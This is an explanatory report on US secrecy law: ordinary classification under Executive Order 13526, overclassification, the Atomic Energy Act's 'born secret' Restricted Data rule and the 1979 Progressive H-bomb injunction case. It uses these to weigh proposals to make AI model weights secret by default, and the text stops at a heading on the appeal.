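# Born-secret classification, the costs of overclassification, and default secrecy for AI model weights

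## How government secrecy normally works, and why AI weights raise the question

In the United States, classified information is information that the government formally protects from disclosure because its release could harm the country's defense or foreign relations. Most of it is secret because an official decided that it should be. Nuclear weapons information is instead secret by default. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that any information that fits the Act's definition is secret from the moment it originates, without an official deciding so. This information is usually called "born secret" or "born classified", and the main decision left to officials is whether to release it.

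Some proposals for advanced AI would similarly make model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, secret by default. Such a rule would depart from the ordinary classification system, so this section describes that system first.

### Levels, clearances and need to know

The president, not Congress, sets the ordinary rules for classification. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009 and which remains in force. Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification. He named the order as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The government's appeals panel was still applying it in a ruling of August 30, 2026, and ISOO had announced no replacement by early November.

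The order sets three classification levels based on the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. The order does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so officials must use their judgment to choose a level.

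A person needs three things to see classified information. An agency must have found them eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. They must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. And they must have a "need to know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that they need this particular information for a lawful government task. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read Top Secret files. For information under exceptional threat, a few senior officials can also set up special access programs, which restrict a secret to a small group under stricter conditions than its classification level normally requires.

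### How officials make information secret, and how the marking spreads

Under the order, information starts out open. To change that, an official with written authority must make what the order terms an original classification decision, and four conditions must hold:

- the official doing the classifying has that authority;
- the government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced;
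- the information falls within one of eight subject areas, among them military plans, intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security;
- the official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, and can say what the damage would be.

Several other rules favor openness. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or use classification to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. When they do classify something, they must set an end date, normally no more than 10 years away and at most 25, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons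 of mass destruction.

The ordinary system comes closest to requiring secrecy before a decision when an employee, contractor or grantee without classification authority produces something that seems to need classifying. That person must protect it as though it were already classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Original classification decisions account for a tiny share of the markings on government documents. The rest come from derivative classification, in which anyone who reuses classified information in a new document, even in paraphrase, must carry over the old marking. This requires no special authority and no new judgment about damage. If the writer drew on several sources, the new document takes the longest period of secrecy among them. Writers can also take their markings from a classification guide, in which an authorized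 official lists which facts about a subject are secret, at what level and for how long.

In fiscal 2004 and 2016, nearly all the classification decisions that agencies reported were derivative, meaning that someone applied another person's earlier decision. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* lists 351,150 original decisions and 15,294,087 derivative ones for fiscal 2004, or about 44 derivative decisions for each original. For fiscal 2016, the office counted 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or roughly 1,400 to one, according to Price (2017), in *National Archives*. Agencies supplied the counts themselves, and changes in how they count may explain some of the increase, so the trend deserves less weight than the high proportion of derivative decisions in both years.

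A mistake in a guide can therefore end up in many documents. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) says inspectors found fault with eight of the nine guides they examined from the Departments of Commerce and State and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Two lacked a signature or the proper authorizing official. Two did not give the classification level for each item, and one did not give proper dates or events for declassification. Three gave no specific reason for secrecy, or were so vague that they left the decision to the user. The sample is small, but in each guide one official's decisions determine how many other people mark their documents.

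### Overclassification

Overclassification means making information secret when it need not be, at too high a level, or for too long. Stamping a summary of newspaper articles Secret would be unnecessary. A report that could do modest harm but is marked Top Secret is classified too high, and a war plan for a country that no longer exists has probably been classified too long. These errors need different remedies. Better initial decisions would help with the newspaper summary, but someone has to go back and review the old war plan.

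The order has a rule against each of these errors. Officials who doubt that information needs to be secret must leave it unclassified, and if they are unsure of the level, they must choose the lower one. They must declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standard. Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently classify information in violation of the order can be sanctioned, as can those who leak. People with access to a secret may challenge its classification, and their agencies must protect them from retribution for doing so.

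These rules have not prevented overclassification. In its 2025 report to the president, ISOO, the office in charge of oversight, listed overclassification among the system's "longstanding systemic issues" and said such problems erode public trust and put national security at risk. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, goes further, calling the problem rampant under administrations of both parties, though Harper writes as an advocate for disclosure. Corrections can also be slow. In August 2026 more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for the appeals panel, and ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines for answering.

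### What model weights are

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on a long series of numbers inside the model, called weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model on a great many examples, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. A model also has an architecture and software to run it, but the weights hold what it has learned, which makes them the costly part to reproduce.

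Many developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. NTIA pointed out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up control of them. Users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing method with no central point from which anyone could withdraw it.

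NTIA was writing about deliberate release, but the same mechanics apply to theft. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the developer can't turn it off. A thief may well keep the file private, so theft doesn't necessarily make the model public. The largest models are more likely to need commercial data centers, and NTIA thought legal demands to take down weights were more likely to work for such models. Such demands would hardly affect a foreign government with its own data centers. Classification would not bring the file back either. Under the executive order, a leaked secret remains legally secret, but that governs what officials and contractors may do with it and has no effect on copies abroad.

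Ordinary classification also has a timing problem, because it depends on an official who can describe the damage disclosure would cause. Developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it once it exists. By the time tests let an official describe the damage, the weights are already on a company's servers and may already be public. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. Default classification is appealing because it avoids this delay by keeping a whole category secret until an official releases an item from it.

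The same ignorance also counts against such a rule, because a legislator who cannot know what a training run will produce has to define the category by a proxy, such as the amount of computing used, and will include models that turn out to be harmless. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It was assessing much weaker models than those of 2026.

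Timing alone does not require a born-secret rule either. A classification guide already lets officials decide in advance that certain results of a government program will be secret as soon as they are produced, and the 30-day provision covers results that officials did not anticipate. Both tools, however, apply only to the government's own information.

### Securing a file and classifying information

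A rule on weights could require protection of the file, restrict who may work on the model or know about it, or forbid publication. People often discuss these three different measures as if they were one.

Protecting the file requires locks, encryption, network defenses and limits on copying. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one example, a June 2026 presidential memo that told agencies to protect the most advanced models, and the data centers they run on, against foreign adversaries. Under a rule that required only protection, a company's researchers could still publish their methods, discuss the model's flaws with outsiders and sell access to it. The drafters would have to state whether the company could also post the weights online, because a duty to guard a file makes little sense if the company is free to give it away.

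Restricting people is much closer to classification. It would bring clearances and need-to-know rules into AI companies, and it could cover knowledge about a model as well as the model itself. Something similar already exists in government. A 2026 executive order directs several departments to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The details of such tests can be secret while the model remains a commercial product. A ban on publication also resembles classification, because it is meant to keep information from the public.

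The executive order on classification defines classification as the process of determining that information is secret, and safeguarding as the set of controls that protect it afterwards. People probably confuse the two because, within the government, classifying information triggers those controls. But a private company can have excellent safeguards without holding any classified information, and an intruder can steal Top Secret information from a badly defended network.

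The government could probably classify the weights of some models today. The Pentagon reportedly plans to train copies of commercial models on classified data inside a secure data center (Engadget, *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*). Derivative classification covers "generating in new form" information that is already classified, and weights trained on secrets plausibly fit that description. In March 2026, ISOO barred agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other unapproved networks, but its notice did not address the status of the weights (ISOO, 2026).

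The order has no category for AI weights, and it covers only information that the government owns, controls or commissioned, which excludes a model that a company trains with its own money on its own data. No federal statute appears to classify weights as a category either, though this conclusion is tentative. Quist describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to have set up a program restricting the spread of information, but that account predates the debate over AI. Unlike the order, those two statutes can make nuclear information secret even when a private person worked it out without the government's help.

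## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret from its creation

Congress wrote the born-secret rule in 1946, when nearly all American nuclear information was already inside a secret government program. The government had kept everything about the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, secret, including its existence. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a general account of the science but held back every technical specification, including the basic physical properties of the heavy elements. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced what happened next in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

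### The draft that would have left basic science free

The first version of the bill, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, provided for "free dissemination of basic scientific information". A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, could restrict only "related technical information", and only within the limits of the Espionage Act, the 1917 law against spying.

McMahon's draft classed theory and any achievable result as basic information, and the processes for achieving the result as technical information. A physicist could presumably have published how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, but the Commission could have restricted the plans of a plant for separating uranium. The draft was strict about materials from the start, giving the government a monopoly over the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors.

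The distinction between basic knowledge and practical know-how was dropped during the Senate hearings. Quist cites W. H. Davis, who told the senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". American physicists had met the same difficulty in 1940, when they voluntarily withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement was basic physics, but it also showed that graphite would work well in a reactor.

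The change had other causes besides the drafting problem. Hewlett found that the senators on McMahon's committee worried more about protecting "the secret" than the scientists did, and that news of Soviet atomic espionage in early 1946 hardened their view. Secretary of War Robert Patterson also warned them about gaps in the Espionage Act. It did not clearly prohibit people from passing on military information by word of mouth unless they had a subversive purpose, and it did not cover militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered themselves.

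In April 1946 the committee stopped distinguishing between basic and technical information. It changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and put the whole subject into a new legal category, Restricted Data. Some members of the House wanted still tighter rules, including a unanimous Commission vote for every release and five more years of military control. Most of their amendments failed, though one motion to send the bill back to committee lost by only nine votes. The bill became law on August 1.

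The senators did not expect the secrecy to last. Their committee's report described the secrets as matters of science and engineering that "other nations can and will discover", and said the protection was weakening every day.

### What counts as Restricted Data

The definitions in the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor both begin with "all data concerning" and then list three subjects. Congress changed some of the wording when it rewrote the law in 1954 to let private companies develop nuclear power.

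| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Materials | "production of fissionable material" | "production of special nuclear material" |
| Energy | use of fissionable material "in the production of power" | use of special nuclear material "in the production of energy" |
| Left out | Data that the Commission finds it can publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | Data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category |

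Data about manufacture would probably have included design anyway, but adding the word "design" made this explicit. "Special nuclear material" means mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which is uranium with an increased share of the isotopes that split easily. According to Quist, Congress adopted the new term so that the term could also cover fusion reactor fuels such as tritium.

The test for release changed more. The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to release data only if publication would not harm defense and security. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* now requires the government to release whatever it can publish "without undue risk", so officials may accept some risk in exchange for a benefit. Congress also gave companies a way to see Restricted Data if they followed the Commission's security rules.

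Congress left the Restricted Data category about as broad as before. Two of its three subjects, materials and energy, have large civilian uses, so in 1954 a new idea for a power station could be Restricted Data, just as a new idea for a bomb could.

### How information becomes secret without a decision

The controls apply as soon as information fits the definition, even if nobody has stamped it or knows that it exists. When officials rule on whether a particular document fits, they are applying a category that Congress defined. In theory, as Quist observes, they judge the danger of information only when they consider releasing it.

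The category also applies regardless of who owns the information. Quist interprets it to include private work and information about other countries' nuclear programs, which stays in the category until officials move it out.

Congress never called Restricted Data "classified" in the Act, but implied that it was by giving officials the power to "declassify" it. Congress also set no levels of secrecy for it, so the Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's powers over information, uses the levels of the ordinary classification system. For example, a document can be "Secret Restricted Data".

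The government can release whole subjects as well as single documents, which limits what is born secret. K. E. Fields, the Commission's general manager, told Congress in 1956 that once the Commission had released an area, new information in that area was not born classified. A 1998 Department of Energy regulation qualified this by letting an official classify new information in a released area if it has not spread widely in public.

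Outsiders struggle to tell which nuclear information is secret. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained to Congress in 1957 that only officials in the release office knew for certain what was open, and that everyone else dared to publish only "what they know to be stale".

### Crimes, intent and injunctions

Only some disclosures of Restricted Data are crimes. The penalties depend on who passes the information on and on what that person intends, knows or has reason to believe. Several provisions set out these penalties, including the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*.

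| Offense | What the prosecution must show about the person's state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
| Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | 10 years in prison; $50,000 fine |
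| Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
| Removing, altering or destroying Restricted Data documents used in certain nuclear work | The same intent | Life in prison; $20,000 fine |
| Passing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, as a present or former government insider | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

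Before 1969, the offenses that require intent could carry the death penalty. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for any offense in the first four rows. The foreign nation does not have to be an enemy, so helping an ally's weapons program would count.

The insider offense covers present and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees, and the employees of those contractors and licensees. A person can commit it without expecting harm, and it carries no prison term.

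Prosecution normally comes after the information has been disclosed. If the government learns of a planned disclosure in advance, the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court to forbid any act that would violate the Atomic Energy Act. An order against publication is a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens.

The Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose the data but does not mention publishing, and it is uncertain whether Congress meant to include it. A 1973 study by the legal scholars Edgar and Schmidt, which the House Committee on Government Operations cited, found nothing in the legislative history that settles the question. The government nonetheless relied on this wording in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

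### A physicist without a clearance

Suppose a university physicist who has never held a security clearance studies how hydrogen bombs work. Using only published papers, she derives a design principle that the government has never released.

She breaks no law by reading the papers. Even if one contained unreleased Restricted Data, she would commit the acquisition offense only if she meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

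Her result becomes Restricted Data as soon as she completes the derivation, because it concerns the design of atomic weapons. This is true even if she never writes it down, because the Act's criminal provisions cover "information" as well as documents. She has broken no law, since the Act does not forbid generating Restricted Data. She may well not know that her result has any special status.

Next she puts her notes in a drawer. Quist suggests that someone in her position could lose the right to possess her own work because she lacks a clearance. But Department of Energy witnesses told the House committee in 1980 that no statute prohibits mere possession of Restricted Data. The criminal provisions support the witnesses, because they punish acquiring the data only when the person acquiring it intends harm.

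If she then explains the result to a colleague, she is communicating Restricted Data. Under the general offense, this is a crime only if she intends harm or has reason to believe the information will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. That would be hard to prove about a private conversation with a trusted American colleague.

If her university is a contractor of any federal agency, the wording of the insider offense appears to cover her as a contractor's employee, even though she has never seen a government secret. To commit the offense, she would still have to know, or have reason to believe, that the result was Restricted Data.

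A private researcher could ask the government whether her work is secret. The Act does not require her to submit papers for clearance, but it does require anyone who makes an "invention or discovery" useful in producing or using atomic energy to apply for a patent or report it to the Department of Energy. A theoretical result may or may not qualify. If it does and she applies for a patent, the department will still learn of it, because the Patent Office must notify the department. She could not patent an invention useful only in a weapon.

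If she does ask, a 1998 rule affects the answer. Quist reports that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The rule fits poorly with the statute, which makes her result secret already. A regulation cannot narrow the category that Congress defined, but this one means the department should not treat her result as Restricted Data until one of those two officials has signed a determination. After that, she could hardly claim not to know its status.

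Finally, she decides to post the paper online. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who publishes a bomb principle online has reason to believe that some foreign government will use it, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction before she posts it. If the government releases the principle, she may publish the paper without either risk.

### Whether Congress meant to cover private work

When Congress passed the 1954 Act, its members knew that nuclear information was secret from creation. The Commission's director of classification had told them in 1953 that reactor information was "born" classified. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired an atomic energy committee of the New York City bar, had urged them to reverse the rule and make most atomic data "born free". A draft of the 1954 bill would have ended secrecy for any Restricted Data after three years unless officials made a specific finding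 to extend it. Congress enacted neither proposal. In 1956 an official panel recommended confining the born-secret rule to weapons, and the Commission opposed that too.

It is much less clear whether Congress meant to include information from people with no connection to the government. Hewlett found that the Commission almost never used the words "born classified" but adopted the concept as a working assumption, claiming authority even over an idea in the mind of a private citizen working at home.

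The Commission first asked for a legal opinion in 1947. Attorney General Tom Clark replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover private work, but he admitted that applying the law to it raised difficulties. He said Congress could remove them by adding a phrase such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the responsible congressional committee, but no action followed.

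For more than a decade the Commission avoided the problem because companies that wanted to work with nuclear secrets signed contracts or access agreements that bound them to secrecy, whatever the statute meant.

That arrangement ran into a problem in 1960, when several companies proposed to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope used in bombs. Centrifuge plants could be small and easy to hide, so the technology might help more countries obtain weapons. Commission staff realized that a company that did not want government secrets would have no reason to sign an access agreement. In 1961 the Commission extended its permit rules to centrifuge work whether or not a company wanted government data, without explaining where it got the authority.

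In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff drafted a broader regulation, known as Part 26, that openly claimed control over privately generated Restricted Data. Anyone would have needed a permit to pass on such data, even a person who had never taken part in government nuclear work.

Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted in 1965 that the Act allowed this. Barrett thought Congress would have plainly announced a step as drastic as controlling private information. In Barrett's view, the section about controlling Restricted Data stated a policy but granted no power. The clearance provisions dealt with contractors, licensees and the Commission's own disclosures, and the criminal sections seemed aimed at treason and conspiracy. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded "substantial merit" in these points but answered that they ignored the context. Parks argued that the information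 sections should be read together in light of Congress's main aim in 1946, which was to protect the secret of the bomb.

The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove specific references to criminal penalties. When the Commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association objected that the reports, testimony and hearings on both Acts had not addressed private data. It argued that Congress had not faced the issue because important private nuclear research began only after 1954. It called the unqualified wording of the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on individual rights, and also thought the regulation was unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union called the regulation a prior restraint. Harold Green, a law professor and former Commission attorney, accepted that the statute gave the Commission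 this authority but doubted that the Constitution allowed it.

The bar association overstated the silence of the legislative record. Patterson testified in 1946 that the Espionage Act left a gap for information "discovered or developed by private persons", and the committee that heard him then wrote a definition covering "all data". This is some evidence that the senators meant to close the gap, though they may have been responding to Patterson's other complaints. They also had little reason to think about private research, because the Atomic Energy Act gave the government a monopoly over the materials and plants such research would need. The statute's wording favors the Commission's reading, but there is little evidence that Congress chose it deliberately.

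The Commission's conduct suggests it saw the weakness. It revised Part 26 again, deferred it for more legal study in January 1969, and never put it into force. Instead, it went back to "no-fund" contracts, in which a company accepted secrecy terms even though the government paid it nothing.

In its 1980 inquiry, the House committee laid out the history but postponed its findings on the Act until it could study newly opened court records from the *Progressive* case. The Department of Energy told the committee that the born-secret concept was as vital as it had been after the war. Representative Paul McCloskey suggested to the department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, that the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases".

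### How far the rule reached in practice

The government has mostly controlled private nuclear information by asking people not to publish it. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed, according to Quist.

By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were well ahead of private industry in centrifuge work, and the Commission saw less reason to share its data with outsiders. Later in the decade it asked four companies to end their centrifuge research, and all four also complied. They had been working under access permits, so their compliance is weak evidence of how the rule would have fared against a firm with no ties to the government.

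A harder case arose in late 1969, when KMS Industries, a Michigan company, was exploring how to start a fusion reaction by firing powerful lasers at tiny pellets of fuel. The company had approached the Commission on its own initiative. KMS wanted a controlled source of energy, but the same physics was relevant to designing hydrogen bombs, so the Commission regarded the company's results as born classified.

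A patent application for fusion fuel pellets shows how the rule could affect an inventor. Keith Brueckner, a KMS physicist, filed it in July 1970. The government treated it as Restricted Data, and in October the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention. The order lasted four years. The Patent Office then refused the patent, saying the pellets were useful only in an atomic weapon. A federal court reversed the refusal in June 1980, nearly ten years after Brueckner applied, because the pellets plainly had other uses. By then the Department of Energy supported Brueckner.

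Others were in the same position as Brueckner. In 1980 the department had secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, all of which it believed contained Restricted Data. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that orders on private applications had lasted 11 years on average. Officials regularly saw private nuclear work through the patent system, but they had no regular way to see it when a researcher simply wrote a paper.

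John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote such a paper in 1976, drawing on unclassified sources to describe a design for a plutonium bomb. Accounts differ on whether the government then classified it, but under the Act this matters less than it would for an ordinary document. If the paper contained unreleased information about weapon design, that information was Restricted Data as soon as Phillips worked it out, and classifying the paper later would only have acknowledged this. If the government had already released everything in it, classifying the paper might have had no effect, since Fygi told the House committee that officials probably could not reclassify properly released Restricted Data.

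The government has in practice relaxed the rule for new ways of enriching uranium. Quist describes a policy, set out in notices from 1967 and 1972, that lets research on methods other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge start openly. The research becomes secret when the method shows "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of nuclear material. The policy spares early research that may lead nowhere from secrecy, but somebody has to judge when a method has become promising.

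On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX, a process that uses lasers to separate isotopes, was Restricted Data. It was the first such ruling under the 1998 regulation. On the government's reading of the Act, information that fit the definition was already secret without a ruling. But the written determination told the people working on SILEX which information the government considered covered, which they could not reliably have learned from the statute alone.

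## How the rule was tested in court: United States v. The Progressive

In March 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, using the born-secret rule to try to stop the magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive* was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. The article was by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had never had official access to the government's secrets.

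A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb to set off a much larger fusion reaction. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way to do this for the American weapons program in 1951. The Christian Science Monitor called their method perhaps the most jealously guarded military secret in the country, though the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had also discovered or stolen it.

### How Morland found the design

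Morland had a degree in economics and had taken only a few science courses. He wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons, and he thought a model of one would make the subject real to his lecture audiences. Morland (2005) also recalled wanting to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

Over about six months he read widely, interviewed scientists and officials, and took the unclassified guided tours at six of the seven factories that made the bomb's parts. Two encyclopedias had printed incomplete drawings of a hydrogen bomb. In November 1978 he showed one of them to a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, who mentioned a part that the drawing lacked. Morland says the remark let him combine the two drawings into one design. He had seen no classified documents, but he relied on conversations with insiders as well as on libraries.

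The government found out because the magazine sent drafts to outside reviewers. One of them, a graduate student, passed a copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), Rathjens urged the editors not to publish and gave the draft to the Department of Energy when they refused. DeVolpi and his three colleagues, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, had reviewed the article themselves and later helped the defense, so they are well informed but not neutral.

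On February 27 the editors sent the department their final version and asked it to check the technical details. Robert Warren (1979), the judge in the case, wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that department officials decided a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine answered on March 7 that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Warren temporarily barred publication until he could hold a fuller hearing.

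### Prior restraint and the test for allowing it

American courts are more hostile to prior restraints, such as injunctions against publication, than to punishment after publication. If the government prosecutes a publisher, the public has at least seen the material and can judge whether the government was right, which an injunction prevents. Courts therefore presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional, and the government bears a heavy burden to show otherwise.

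The exception for national security comes from *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 decision in which the Supreme Court said that a government at war could block publication of the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of its troops. Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The newspapers won six to three. The justices in the majority gave different reasons, but Justice Potter Stewart wrote the test that mattered most in 1979, which was whether disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

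The word "surely" makes this test very demanding. In *'Born Classified'*, James Goodale (1979) noted that the *Times* had asked the Court in 1971 to require near certainty, with a direct causal chain from publication to disaster. Goodale was an executive of the newspaper's parent company and had an interest in a strict test, but Justice William Brennan also emphasized "surely" when he returned to Stewart's words in a 1976 case.

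### Whether public facts can add up to a secret

The government argued that it did not matter where Morland had got his information. In a brief that Goodale quotes, its lawyers said that Congress had made nuclear data "classified at birth" so that nobody could release it before officials could assess it. They accepted that some of the facts in the article were public, but argued that public facts could become secret once someone had selected them, put them together and shown how they fit, if publishing the result would cause immediate and irreparable harm. On this view, a court should compare the practical effect of the new article with that of everything already in print.

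This makes some sense, because the open literature contained right, wrong and irrelevant ideas about hydrogen bombs, and knowing which ones to use would help a weapons designer a good deal. Warren gave an example from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on the chain reaction overlooked that neutrons from one fission could cause others. The point now seems elementary, but no nuclear physicist caught the oversight for about a year.

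The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. The Act requires that defendants have reason to believe that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and they could hardly have believed this if the magazine was right. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne scientists, submitted affidavits showing where the disputed concepts appeared in open sources.

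Goodale objected more broadly that every invention combines known facts, so the government's theory would let it take control of any new idea about atomic weapons as soon as someone thought of it. The theory also means that the more original thinking a private writer contributes, the stronger the case for suppressing the work. The writer has no reliable way to tell when a collection of facts has become a secret, because none of the facts is secret by itself.

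### Warren's ruling

Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. Because such an order preserves the status quo until trial, he had to decide only whether the government was likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and whether the balance of harms and the public interest favored an injunction. He relied on written statements by experts on both sides. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supported the magazine, had suggested an independent panel to advise him, but he thought it would only produce more conflicting opinions.

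Warren found that the article was more accurate and complete than anything in the public literature, and that it contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. His ruling therefore does not depend entirely on the argument about combining public facts. He gave weight to a statement from Hans Bethe, the physicist whose own hydrogen bomb article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950. Bethe said that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described.

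Warren doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because that takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a bomb sooner.

Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers case. The Papers covered events three to twenty years old. The government had not convincingly explained in 1971 how publishing them would harm national security, beyond causing some embarrassment. And Congress had passed a statute specifically on nuclear data, which he considered the most important difference.

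The statute does not mention publishing, so it helped the government only if its wording covered publication anyway. Warren said he was convinced that it did but gave no reasons. Goodale had argued the opposite three days earlier. The Espionage Act uses very similar language, and in the Pentagon Papers litigation the trial judge in New York had held that Congress deliberately left publication out of the relevant section. Justice William Douglas agreed with that reading.

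Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. Because of this "disparity of risk", he treated publication as comparable to revealing troop movements in wartime, and therefore within the exception in *Near*.

This reasoning does not fit Stewart's test very well. A comparison of risks will favor the government whenever the possible harm is large enough, even if it is unlikely, while Stewart required harm that would surely follow. Warren's findings contain both standards. He wrote that the article "could" speed up a foreign weapons program and that publishing it "will" cause direct and immediate damage. The Secretary of Defense had claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of hydrogen bombs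 spreading. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the government had failed to meet the standard. Warren's approach may still be defensible, because waiting for certainty about a weapon like this could mean acting too late, but it is a looser test than the one he said he applied.

Warren was reluctant to issue the order. He first offered both sides ten days with a panel of five mediators, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. The editors declined, and their lawyer, Earl Munson, told him that their First Amendment rights were not negotiable. The Press, in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), reported that Warren was disappointed and had hoped to avoid setting "a dangerous precedent".

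Secrecy also limited the defendants' part in their own case. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have bound them to silence. Their lawyers accepted clearances, so they could not discuss the secret evidence with their clients. Morland says he did not learn which three concepts the government was trying to protect until September, when he read censored copies of the court papers after the case had ended.

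### The reports on the library shelves

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found UCRL-4725, a report on 1956 bomb tests, on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and sent copies to newspapers. Officials had declassified it and another report, UCRL-5280, by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the government could not suppress information it had made public.

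The reports badly weakened the claim that the article would reveal something new. On June 11 the two sides agreed in writing that UCRL-5280 disclosed all three concepts the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The published version of Warren's next opinion lists them as separate stages, compression, and radiation coupling. The government now had to argue that a mistaken release did not count, and that the injunction was still useful because nobody else had published an equally accurate and detailed account.

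Warren accepted this on June 15. He relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. Staff had removed the reports as soon as they discovered the error, and he could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had seen them. He dismissed newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculation.

The earlier ruling gives Warren less support than he thought. That court distinguished rumor from official disclosure because readers have good reason to believe an official who is in a position to know. Readers would have the same reason to believe a weapons laboratory's own report, regardless of how it reached the shelf. The government had the burden of showing that publication would do further damage, so the uncertainty about who had read the reports should also have counted against it.

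### The appeal and the government's withdrawal

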